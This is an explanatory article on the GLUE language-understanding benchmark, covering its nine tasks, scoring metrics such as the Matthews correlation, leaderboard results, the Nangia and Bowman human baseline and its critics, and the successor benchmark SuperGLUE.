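# The GLUE benchmark for natural language understanding and its out-of-distribution test sets

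## The nine GLUE tasks and how they are scored

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems and scoring rules that lets researchers compare programs that process written English. In each of its nine tasks, a program reads one sentence or a pair of sentences and returns a short answer, such as whether the sentence is grammatical or whether two questions ask the same thing. The GLUE score is the average of the nine results. A group from New York University, the University of Washington and the AI company DeepMind released the benchmark in 2018. It became the standard test for pretrained language models, and the best of these passed its human baseline within about a year. To find out whether a high GLUE score carries over to text from other sources, researchers have kept GLUE's training data and changed the test data.

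Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted GLUE to require systems to carry knowledge from one task to another. They wrote that people understand language in a general way, whereas most models of the time did one task and struggled with text from other domains. A model trained to classify film reviews as good or bad, for example, could do nothing else and might do badly even on restaurant reviews. GLUE therefore includes several tasks with very little training data. Entrants may still train a separate model from scratch for each of the nine tasks, but Wang and colleagues expected the small tasks to make that approach uncompetitive.

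Wang and colleagues built all nine tasks from existing datasets, because researchers in the field had, in effect, already agreed that these were hard and interesting. Two other collections of the time were similar. SentEval accepted only systems that turn each sentence into a list of numbers without looking at the other sentence of a pair, and many of its tasks were variations on sentiment. The other, decaNLP, recast ten quite different problems as question answering, which Wang and colleagues considered more ambitious but less practical in the short run.

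### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the two kinds of test

A pretrained model is a neural network that has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text. It typically learns to predict a missing word or the next word, so the text itself contains the right answers and nobody has to annotate it. In the process, the network learns about grammar, word meaning and common facts, which it can use for other tasks. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as thousands of snippets from film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative". The same pretrained model can be used for all nine GLUE tasks, with a separate round of fine-tuning for each.

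Developers usually split a labelled dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training set. They use the validation set (or development set) to choose settings, such as how long to train, and the test set to measure the final model's performance.

An in-distribution (ID) test uses examples collected in the same way as the training examples. For a model trained on film reviews, these would be other film reviews from the same collection. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source, genre or method of construction, such as product reviews or sentences written by a linguist. An ID test cannot show whether the model has learned the task or only patterns specific to one dataset, because the test contains the same patterns. GLUE is mostly an ID benchmark, except for CoLA and MNLI, where about half of the test items come from sources absent from the training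 set.

### The tasks

The table gives each task's source, size and metric, and one labelled example. The exact counts come from TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, and most of the examples appear on Hugging Face's GLUE page. The CoLA example is from a random sample in Warstadt, Singh and Bowman's *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). The MNLI example is from Williams, Nangia and Bowman's *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). The QQP example is from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), a study of how well people do on GLUE.

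| Task | Source text | Training examples | Test examples | Metric | Example and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Linguistics books and articles | 8,551 | 1,063 | Matthews correlation | "many evidence was provided": unacceptable |
| SST-2 | Film reviews | 67,349 | 1,821 | Accuracy | "hide new secretions from the parental units": negative |
| MRPC | Online news | 3,668 | 1,725 | Accuracy and F1 | A sentence in which Amrozi accuses a brother of distorting evidence, and a rewording of it: equivalent |
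| QQP | Questions on the website Quora | 363,846 | 390,965 | Accuracy and F1 | "What are the best resources for learning Ukrainian?" and the same question about Turkish: not duplicates |
| STS-B | News, captions, forums | 5,749 | 1,379 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | "A plane is taking off." / "An air plane is taking off.": 5.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 392,702 | 19,643 | Accuracy on two halves | "Met my first girlfriend that way." / "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later.": contradiction |
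| QNLI | Wikipedia | 104,743 | 5,463 | Accuracy | "When did the third Digimon series begin?" / a sentence on the darker tone of *Digimon Tamers*: not entailment |
| RTE | News and Wikipedia | 2,490 | 3,000 | Accuracy | "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." / "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq.": not entailment |
| WNLI | Pronoun puzzles; fiction in the test set | 635 | 146 | Accuracy | A pin goes through a carrot and comes out, and "it had a hole" / "The carrot had a hole.": entailment |

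Published counts differ slightly. Wang and colleagues give 634 training examples for WNLI, and Nangia and Bowman count 147 test items. Wang and colleagues also give 7,000 training pairs for STS-B, which seems to include the 1,500 validation pairs.

The tasks vary widely in size. QQP and MNLI together hold about four fifths of GLUE's training examples, and QQP alone holds about 92 per cent of the test examples. WNLI has only about 630 training examples.

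The task in CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, is to decide whether a sentence is acceptable English. Warstadt and colleagues gathered its 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including textbooks and a well-known 1967 dissertation. Linguists arguing for a rule of grammar usually pair an acceptable sentence with a nearly identical one that breaks the rule, so the unacceptable sentences in CoLA tend to have a single fault and closely resemble acceptable ones. Most labels are the original author's own judgment. Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that are odd for reasons linguists don't count as grammatical, such as those that contain invented words or whose only fault is ending in a preposition. They also replaced rare words so that failures would reflect grammar and not vocabulary.

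SST-2 is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The program classifies the sentiment of a piece of a film review as positive or negative. Some of the training pieces are not full sentences, as the example in the table shows.

MRPC, QQP and STS-B all concern sameness of meaning. For MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, a program extracted pairs of similar sentences from online news, and people then judged whether the two were equivalent. QQP, or Quora Question Pairs, has the same form, with questions from users of a question-and-answer site. In STS-B, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, the answer is a number. The dataset comes from a series of annual competitions between 2012 and 2017, and Cer, Diab and colleagues, who assembled it in *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (2017), describe a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means that two sentences are completely equivalent, a 3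 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information, a 1 that they merely share a topic. (Wang and colleagues give the scale as 1 to 5, but the lowest grade in the original is 0, for a pair with nothing in common.)

The other four tasks take the form of natural language inference, or NLI. The program reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if the premise makes it false, and neutral otherwise. MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, is the only GLUE task with all three labels. Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. Williams and colleagues showed each premise to a paid online worker and asked for three new sentences: one that is definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and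 one that is definitely incorrect. This procedure fixes the labels in advance and keeps the three classes about equal in size. For the validation and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the majority label among the five became the official one. No label got three votes on 1.8 per cent of these pairs, which is why GLUE's test set has 357 fewer pairs than the 20,000 that Williams and colleagues drew.

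Five of the ten genres appear in the training set. The test set has a "matched" half from these five and a "mismatched" half from the other five, and GLUE reports accuracy on each.

RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) is much smaller and older. Wang and colleagues combined data from the first, second, third and fifth annual RTE competitions and, because some used three labels and others two, merged neutral and contradiction into one label, "not entailment". QNLI and WNLI use the same two labels, though neither began as an inference task.

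### How questions and pronoun puzzles became inference tasks

Wang and colleagues built QNLI from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, where each item consists of a Wikipedia paragraph, a question that an annotator wrote about it, and an answer that appears in the paragraph. The original task is to mark the exact words of the answer. Wang and colleagues turned this into a yes-or-no task by pairing the question with each sentence of the paragraph. The label is "entailment" if the sentence contains the answer and "not entailment" if it does not.

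Left at that, the task would have been easy, because the sentence with the answer usually shares the most words with the question. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between the question and each sentence, using averages of word vectors (lists of numbers that place words of related meaning close together), and selected cases by the result. They kept all the cases in which the most similar sentence was not the one with the answer. To these they added an equal number in which the right sentence was the most similar but another came a close second. A rule that always picks the most similar sentence thus succeeds on only half of the selected cases. The conversion also changes what the task demands. A system no longer has to find the exact answer, but it can no longer assume that the text in front of it contains one. (An early release of QNLI had a flaw that made the task easier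 than intended, and Wang and colleagues replaced it.)

WNLI comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of reading puzzles about pronouns. In the carrot example, the reader must decide whether "it" refers to the carrot or the pin. Grammar permits both, so the reader has to use knowledge of pins and carrots. The puzzles were written by hand so that simple word statistics would not help, because a single word or phrase decides each case.

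Wang and colleagues made the sentence pairs by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn. The carrot passage becomes the premise. The hypothesis "The carrot had a hole" is labeled "entailment", and "The pin had a hole" is labeled "not entailment". In the original challenge a system chooses between the candidates, so it can reason by elimination. In WNLI each pair is scored separately, so a system can accept both hypotheses or reject both. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a WNLI score does not correspond systematically to a score on the original puzzles.

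The challenge's creators privately shared the test pairs, which are new and come from fiction books. The two labels are equally common in the training set, but about 65 per cent of the test pairs are labelled "not entailment".

### Metrics for classes of unequal size

Most GLUE tasks use accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy works well when the labels are about equally common, as they are in SST-2, QNLI and RTE. It works less well for CoLA, where 70.5 per cent of sentences are acceptable, because a program that labels every sentence acceptable gets that same accuracy without having learned any grammar.

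The alternatives start from four counts. Call one of the two labels positive. Then:

- true positives (TP) are positive items that the program labels positive;
- false negatives (FN) are positive items that it labels negative;
- true negatives (TN) are negative items that it labels negative;
- false positives (FP) are negative items that it labels positive.

In these terms the three metrics are as follows.

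Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's positive answers that are right, TP / (TP + FP), and recall is the share of the truly positive items that it finds, TP / (TP + FN). The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two values, so F1 is high only when both are high. F1 runs from 0 to 1. The Matthews correlation runs from −1, when every answer is wrong, to 1, when every answer is right, and tossing a coin gives 0 on average. GLUE multiplies all of these scores by 100.

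The three measures can give very different scores for the same predictions. In an invented example, a program judges 100 sentences, of which 70 are acceptable and 30 are not. It correctly identifies 65 of the acceptable sentences but only 15 of the unacceptable ones, so TP = 65, FN = 5, TN = 15 and FP = 15. Its accuracy is 80 per cent. Its F1 is 130 / 150, or 0.87. Its Matthews correlation is (975 − 75) / √(80 × 70 × 30 × 20), which is 900 / 1,833, or 0.49. The program misses half of the unacceptable sentences, and only the Matthews correlation is low enough to reflect this. A CoLA score of 60 is therefore much better than an accuracy of 60 per cent.

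Chicco and Jurman make the general case for the Matthews correlation in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020). In one of their examples, 91 of 100 patients are ill, and a classifier labels 90 of the ill patients correctly and all nine healthy ones wrongly. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its Matthews correlation is −0.03. They trace the trouble with F1 to two properties that the Matthews correlation lacks. F1 ignores true negatives, and its value changes if one swaps the names of the two classes. For a classifier that always gives the same answer, the Matthews formula yields zero divided by zero, and they show that the sensible value in that case is 0.

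On the three GLUE tasks with unbalanced labels, the score of a program that always gives the same label can be calculated from the scoring formulas and the share of each label. In MRPC, 68 per cent of the pairs are paraphrases, and in QQP, 63 per cent are not duplicates.

| Task | Constant answer | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | acceptable | 70.5 | 82.7 | 0 |
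| MRPC | paraphrase | 68 | 81 | 0 |
| QQP | not duplicate | 63 | 0 | 0 |

F1 suits QQP because duplicates are the rarer class and count as positive, so a program that never finds one gets an F1 of zero. In MRPC the positive class is the more common one, and F1 is even higher than accuracy for a program that always answers "paraphrase". The average of accuracy and F1 is 74.5 on MRPC and 31.5 on QQP for a program that always gives the more common answer. The QQP figure is approximate because, as Wang and colleagues noticed, the test set has a different balance of labels from the training set.

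Wang and colleagues took their metrics from earlier work. For CoLA, they followed Warstadt and colleagues, who chose the Matthews correlation because accuracy and F1 favour classifiers biased towards the larger class. For MRPC, they followed earlier papers on that dataset. Researchers building corpora like CoLA still use the Matthews correlation. For example, *QFrCoLA* (2025), which presents a corpus of acceptability judgments for Quebec French, uses it alongside accuracy.

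STS-B needs a different kind of metric, since its labels are numbers on a scale. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the program's numbers and the human ones follow a straight line. If x stands for the program's scores, y for the human scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so it depends only on whether the program puts the pairs in the right order. Neither correlation requires the program to use the human scale. In the 2017 competition, some systems returned values between 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 5, which does not lower either correlation. The Matthews correlation is the Pearson correlation when both variables can only be 0 or 1, so CoLA and STS-B use closely related measures.

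### The rules for submissions

To get a GLUE score, a team downloads the training data and test sentences for all nine tasks, trains its system, and uploads the system's answers to the GLUE website. A script there compares the answers with the correct labels and displays the nine results and their average on a public leaderboard. The site also reports results on a small hand-written diagnostic set, which does not count toward the GLUE score.

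Wang and colleagues obtained the test labels for four of the tasks, CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI, privately from the people who made the datasets. These labels have never been public, so nobody can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The other five test sets do not have this protection.

Each user may submit only twice a day, to keep teams from fitting their systems to the private labels by trial and error. In WNLI, for example, one more right answer raises accuracy by about 0.7 points, so a team could change a single answer, upload again and learn from the new score whether the change was correct. The limit slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

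GLUE only requires a system to accept single sentences and sentence pairs and to produce the right type of answer. The system can have any architecture, any amount of sharing between tasks, and outside training data. For MNLI, Wang and colleagues recommend adding 550,000 labelled pairs from an older inference corpus based on image captions. Two systems on the leaderboard may therefore differ in design, size, pretraining text and labelled data, and the difference between their scores does not show which of these was responsible.

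### A GLUE score worked out

The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, its score is their unweighted average.

For example, Nangia and Bowman list the results of fine-tuning BERT-large on each task. BERT-large is the larger version of BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018.

| Task | Reported results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 60.5 |
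| SST-2 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| MRPC | 85.4 accuracy, 89.3 F1 | 87.35 |
| STS-B | 87.6 Pearson, 86.5 Spearman | 87.05 |
| QQP | 89.3 accuracy, 72.1 F1 | 80.7 |
| MNLI | 86.7 matched, 85.9 mismatched | 86.3 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |

The nine task scores add up to 724.7, for an average of 80.5. Averaging the thirteen reported numbers directly gives 82.0, because the tasks with two metrics then count double. The QNLI score is for the original release of that task. BERT-large scored 1.6 points higher on the corrected release, which would raise its GLUE score by about 0.2.

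The overall score has no simple meaning as a percentage because it averages accuracies, F1 scores and correlations. A program that ignores its input can also score about 40, by giving the most common label for every item in each task and the same number for every pair in STS-B. It would get 0 for CoLA and STS-B, about 50 each for SST-2, QNLI and RTE, 74.5 for MRPC, 31.5 for QQP, 36 for MNLI and 65 for WNLI. BERT-large's 80.5 is roughly two thirds of the way from this baseline to a perfect score.

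Each task counts for one ninth of the overall score whatever its size, so WNLI, with 146 test items, counts as much as QQP, with 390,965. One WNLI item affects its task's accuracy as much as about 2,700 QQP pairs affect theirs. Equal weights fit what Wang and colleagues wanted, since weighting by size would have made GLUE mostly a test of Quora questions. But with equal weights, a handful of sentences can decide a comparison between two strong systems.

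BERT-large scored 65.1 on WNLI, which corresponds to 95 right answers out of 146, exactly what a program gets by always answering "not entailment". Getting the other 51 right would raise its GLUE score by 3.9 points. On QQP it got roughly 42,000 pairs wrong, and getting them all right would raise the score by 2.1 points.

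## Leaderboard scores and the human baseline

When GLUE launched in 2018, the best system scored 70.0. Wang and colleagues built it around a BiLSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and ELMo, an early pretrained model that represents each word based on the words around it. They trained the BiLSTM on all nine tasks together. A plain BiLSTM without ELMo, trained on each task separately, scored 63.9. None of their systems did better on WNLI than a program that always answers "not entailment", so they entered that program's score, 65.1, for every system. On RTE, where guessing gets about 50, their best result was 59.2.

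In little over a year the top score rose by 18 points.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, at launch | BiLSTM with ELMo | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| 2018 | BERT-large | 80.5 |
| May 2019 | BigBird | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | *Human baseline* | 87.1 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | 88.5 |
| By January 2022 | T5 | 90.3 |
| By January 2022 | DeBERTa | 90.8 |
| By January 2022 | ERNIE | 91.1 |
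| By January 2022 | Turing NLR v5 | 91.2 |
| By January 2022 | Vega v1 | 91.3 |

The GPT figure comes from Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, which introduces a successor to GLUE by the same six authors and two others. They give BERT 80.2, while Nangia and Bowman list 80.5. *RoBERTa* (2019) includes the leaderboard from 25 July 2019, and Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) reproduce the one from 1 January 2022 in *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation*.

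All the systems in the table from GPT onwards are large pretrained models. OpenAI trained GPT to predict the next word of a text, while Google trained BERT to fill in hidden words. BigBird is a version of BERT fine-tuned on all the sentence-pair tasks at once. XLNet learned to predict words in many different orders. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT-large, but its developers trained it longer and on more text.

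### Why GLUE suited pretrained models

GPT and BERT came out within months of GLUE, and their developers used the benchmark to show what the models could do. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues say GLUE suited these models because its tasks varied in training-set size, genre and type, its input format was simple, and it did not restrict how a system worked.

On tasks with small training sets, systems did better when they could draw on knowledge from other data. RTE has only 2,490 training examples, far too few to teach a network English from scratch, and at launch systems got about 56 per cent of its test pairs right. By early July 2019 the best score was 86.3 per cent. A pretrained network already has the vocabulary and grammar, so it mainly has to learn what counts as entailment. Developers could also use labelled data from a related task. RoBERTa's developers fine-tuned their model on MNLI's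 390,000 pairs before continuing with RTE, STS-B and MRPC.

BERT's input format also helped. To use BERT on a pair of sentences, a developer joins them into one text with a marker in between, runs it through the network, and trains a small classifier on the network's output at one fixed position. The same method works for every GLUE task and needs only a different classifier. It could not have been used on SentEval, where a system may not read the two sentences together, or on decaNLP, which forbids task-specific parameters and so rules out a separate classifier for each task.

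GLUE was meant to encourage models that share knowledge between tasks. In its original experiments, joint training scored 70.0, while the best separately trained networks reached 66.5. BERT and RoBERTa instead shared knowledge mainly through pretraining, and *RoBERTa* reports the highest average of its day without any joint fine-tuning.

GLUE gives each system a single score, so a developer could compare a new model with every earlier entry.

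### Differences between entries

That single figure reflects several factors, including ensembling and the amount of pretraining text. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) illustrates this with RoBERTa. For each task, its leaderboard entry combined the answers of five to seven fine-tuned models. Its developers pretrained it on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 13 for BERT-large.

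The RoBERTa paper also measured these effects separately, using single models and MNLI's validation data. BERT-large scored 86.6. RoBERTa scored 89.0 with 16 gigabytes of text, 89.3 with 160, and 90.2 after five times as many training steps. The network's design stayed the same, and 2.4 points of the 3.6-point gain came from changes to the training recipe on comparable text, with the other 1.2 from more data and longer training.

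Some entrants also changed the form of a task. Wang and colleagues designed QNLI so that a system judges each pair of question and sentence separately. By 2019, leading entrants compared all the candidate sentences for a question and marked one as containing the answer. *RoBERTa* describes this as a significant simplification but uses it for its leaderboard entry to keep up with the others. That entry scored 98.9 on QNLI, while a single RoBERTa model that judged each pair separately scored 94.7 on the validation data. The difference adds nearly half a point to the GLUE score, though part of it comes from combining models.

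For WNLI, RoBERTa's developers replaced the sentence pairs with a version of the data that marks the pronoun and the noun phrase it might refer to. They used a program to extract the other noun phrases from each sentence, then trained the model to score the correct phrase above the rest. This restores the choice between candidates that the original Winograd puzzles offer and that WNLI had removed. The method can use only the training examples in which the marked phrase is the right one, which make up less than half of the set, but it still raised RoBERTa's score from the usual 65.1 to 89.0.

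### The human-baseline study

Nangia and Bowman wanted to know how much room for progress remained on GLUE. Other researchers had measured human performance on some of the tasks, but by different methods, so Nangia and Bowman measured it on all nine in the same way.

Nangia and Bowman hired workers through Hybrid, an online platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Before starting each task, workers read instructions and labelled 20 random examples from the validation set, and they could check the correct answers as they went. Workers who got less than 65 per cent right could not continue. This was a weak filter, because the platform could not fully stop workers from changing an answer after seeing the correct one. Nangia and Bowman paid about 7.60 dollars an hour for the training and an average of 17 dollars an hour for the main work.

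The main round of annotation covered 500 random test items per task, except in WNLI, where it covered 145. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority label became the human answer. When two labels tied, as happened on about 2 per cent of MNLI pairs, Nangia and Bowman used the one more common in the validation set. For STS-B, the human answer was the average of the five ratings. The GLUE website scores only complete test sets, so Nangia and Bowman sent the human answers to the organisers, who scored them privately.

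The table gives task scores. "Unanimous" refers to the items on which all five workers agreed. The last three columns are for BERT-large fine-tuned on at most 5,000, 1,000 or 500 examples per task.

| Task | Human | BERT | Human, unanimous | BERT, unanimous | BERT, 5,000 | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 37.2 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 88.1 |
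| MRPC | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 77.4 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 87.1 | 96.8 | 89.1 | 86.5 | 83.0 | 76.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 85.3 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 63.3 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 98.9 | 93.6 | 76.7 | 67.4 | 62.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 97.4 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 61.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.5 | 59.3 | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
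| Average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 68.5 |

(The averages are those that Nangia and Bowman printed. The task scores for 5,000 and 1,000 examples in fact average 77.2 and 72.8.)

The workers scored 87.1 overall and beat both BERT and BigBird on six tasks, including WNLI by about 30 points. They lost on MRPC, QQP and QNLI. They were more than ten points behind on QQP, which poses the seemingly easy task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman attribute this to how the data was labelled. They did not have QQP's labelling guidelines and could not write simple instructions that matched its labels. The workers saw only 20 examples, while BERT learned the labellers' habits from 364,000.

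They tested this explanation in two ways. The first was to keep only the items with a unanimous vote, which should remove cases that the instructions left unclear as well as cases that are difficult for anyone. BERT had seen plenty of labels, so unclear instructions should not have hurt it, and it should gain less from the selection. The workers' score rose by 6.6 points and BERT's by 3.0, which widened the gap from 6.6 to 10.2 points. The workers moved ahead of BERT on MRPC and QNLI and closed two thirds of the distance on QQP. But the selection itself favours people, because items on which five workers agree are probably easy for people. The workers' score of 93.7 therefore supports the explanation about unclear instructions but is not a fair human score for the whole of GLUE.

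The second test gave BERT less training data. It scored below the workers on QNLI with 5,000 examples, and on MRPC and QQP with 1,000. On MNLI it lost almost ten points when its training set shrank from 393,000 examples to 5,000, and another 14 when it shrank to 500. With 500 examples per task, BERT-large had a lower average score than the best BiLSTM system at launch, which had all the training data. QNLI was the exception among the large tasks, with a total drop of only seven points, possibly because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which is also part of BERT's pretraining text.

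BERT's scores on MNLI and RTE, two versions of the same problem, also appear to depend on the amount of training data. The workers did equally well on both, but BERT scored 86.3 on MNLI and 70.1 on RTE, which has less than a hundredth as many training examples. Nangia and Bowman concluded that GLUE had little room left for improvement and that future benchmarks should focus on learning from small training sets.

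Nangia and Bowman called their human baseline conservative, and the CoLA scores offer some support. Their crowdworkers scored 66.4, while the majority vote of five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study by Warstadt and colleagues scored 71.3 on 200 sentences.

### Whether the models passed the baseline

In early July 2019, XLNet's score of 88.4 was 1.3 points above the human baseline. XLNet exceeded the baseline on four tasks, the three on which BERT had already exceeded it plus CoLA.

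XLNet's lead over the human baseline depended on WNLI. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues report that the best score on that task had just jumped from 65.1 to 90.4, and the copy of the leaderboard in *RoBERTa* confirms that the 90.4 came from the XLNet entry that averaged 88.4. With 65.1 on WNLI, XLNet would have averaged 85.6, which is 2.8 points lower and below the human baseline. The difference between 65.1 and 90.4 is 37 of the task's 146 sentence pairs, and getting 18 of those 37 wrong would have erased the lead.

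MT-DNN, the published name of the method behind BigBird, improved in the same way. Its score rose from 83.9 in May to 87.6 in July, and 2.7 of those 3.7 points came from WNLI.

However, WNLI held the models' average down. The workers were still 5.5 points ahead of XLNet on it. Without WNLI, the human average over the other eight tasks is 85.9, and BigBird's in May 2019 was 86.2, so by that measure the models had caught up with the workers two months earlier.

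The results by task are more informative than either average. The table below compares the workers with XLNet and three later entries. The last row excludes MRPC, QQP and QNLI, where the workers were at a disadvantage from the start. *RoBERTa*'s copy of the leaderboard has only one metric each for MRPC, QQP and STS-B, so the XLNet column omits the two paraphrase tasks and uses a single correlation for STS-B.

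| Task | Human | XLNet, July 2019 | DeBERTa | Turing NLR v5 | Vega v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 66.4 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | n/a | 93.0 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| STS-B | 92.7 | 91.6 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.3 |
| QQP | 70.0 | n/a | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
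| RTE | 93.6 | 86.3 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.4 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 90.4 | 94.5 | 95.9 | 97.9 |
| All nine | 87.1 | 88.4 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |
| Without MRPC, QQP, QNLI | 89.8 | 87.2 | 90.2 | 91.0 | 91.2 |

On the remaining six tasks, XLNet was 2.6 points behind the crowdworkers, so the claim that machines had passed people in July 2019 depended on tasks with unclear instructions and on a simplified QNLI. By January 2022, the best systems were also ahead on these six tasks, but most of their lead came from CoLA, where linguists do better than crowdworkers. On the other five, the top systems and the crowdworkers scored almost the same.

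Microsoft wrote that Turing NLR v5 was the first model to reach human parity on MNLI and RTE, the last two tasks where no model had done so. Zhong and colleagues, from the Chinese company JD.com and several universities, wrote that Vega v1 was the first to exceed the human scores on SST-2 and WNLI. Its margin on SST-2 was 0.1 points, and their copy of the leaderboard also lists a DeBERTa-based entry at 96.6 on WNLI. No system in that copy matched the human scores on all nine tasks, although Turing NLR v5 fell short only on SST-2, by 0.2 points.

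Vega v1 got its WNLI score with transductive fine-tuning. The model labels the test sentences, and the developers then train it further on those guesses together with the real training data, repeating the cycle until it stops helping. They used a variant of this method on CoLA. The correct labels stay hidden, but the system adapts to the exact test sentences, which a person who answers them once cannot do.

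On the hand-written diagnostic set, however, models still scored well below humans. Wang, Singh and colleagues asked six language researchers to label part of it, and the researchers averaged 0.80 on a three-class version of the Matthews correlation. The best models scored 0.42 in July 2019 and did no better than chance on some types of sentence.

### Objections to the human scores

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue that comparisons of this kind are unfair to people. They noted that the human baseline had by then fallen to 23rd place on the GLUE leaderboard, but their detailed study covers SuperGLUE and the question-answering dataset SQuAD. SuperGLUE reuses GLUE's RTE task and Nangia and Bowman's human score for it, so the 2023 findings about RTE also apply to GLUE. The other findings have to be checked against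 GLUE individually.

One objection to the comparison is that the workers labelled only a sample of the test items, while the systems answer all of them. For RTE, the workers labelled 500 of the 3,000 pairs. For six parts of SuperGLUE they labelled only 100 items, which in one case is 3 per cent of the test set. For QQP, in GLUE, they labelled 500 of 390,965 pairs. A random sample does not favour either side, but it adds noise. A score of 93.6 on 500 items has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the differences between the workers' result on RTE and DeBERTa's 93.2 or Turing NLR v5's 94.1 are within the noise. So is Vega v1's 0.1-point lead on SST-2. Leads of ten points or more on MRPC and QQP are far too large to be noise.

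The objection about pay mostly concerns SuperGLUE. The human score for ReCoRD, one of its reading tasks, comes from workers who earned 3.60 dollars an hour. Nobody published the pay for MultiRC, another reading task, on which people got 18 per cent of the answers wrong. For GLUE's human baseline, Nangia and Bowman paid much more, 17 dollars an hour, though less than half of that during the training phase. Declerck and colleagues also criticise SuperGLUE for combining votes differently from task to task, a criticism that does not apply to GLUE's baseline.

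Declerck and colleagues complain that studies often say little about who the annotators were or what guidance they had. This criticism does not fit Nangia and Bowman well, since they put their instructions online. Their problem was that nobody could write instructions that matched the QQP labels. Declerck and colleagues also found test items whose labels look wrong. In one RTE pair, the premise is that a girl was found in Drummondville and the hypothesis is that Drummondville contains the girl, but the official label is "not entailment". A system can learn such labeling habits from the training data, while a person who reasons carefully is marked wrong.

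Declerck and colleagues recommend training and paying annotators better and publishing every individual annotation. They conclude that nobody has real evidence of superhuman language ability, but that without better experiments nobody can claim people are still ahead either. For GLUE, the objections about instructions and labels matter more than those about pay and sample size, because they point to a bias in one direction and apply to the tasks where the machines' lead is largest.

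### SuperGLUE

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues accepted that GLUE no longer measured progress well and replaced it with SuperGLUE. They kept the public leaderboard, private test labels, unweighted average and diagnostic set, along with RTE and WNLI, the two tasks they considered hardest. WNLI returned to something like its original form, in which the system decides whether a marked pronoun in a sentence refers to a marked noun. Its training, validation and test sets also no longer share sentences. In GLUE's version, some validation sentences had also appeared in training with the opposite label, so a model that memorised its training data could score far below chance.

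To find new tasks, they published a call for proposals and received about 30. They ran a BERT system and a group of human annotators on the suitable ones, and dropped any task that was too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. Six survived:

- BoolQ: answering a yes-or-no question about a paragraph;
- CB: deciding whether a writer or speaker is committed to a statement embedded in a sentence;
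- COPA: choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event;
- MultiRC: judging several possible answers to a question that draws on more than one sentence;
- ReCoRD: filling in a missing name after reading a news article;
- WiC: deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences.

SuperGLUE's tasks go beyond the single sentences and sentence pairs of GLUE, and some require the system to read a whole paragraph. The tasks also follow Nangia and Bowman's advice on data. Three of the eight have fewer than 1,000 training examples, and only one has more than 10,000.

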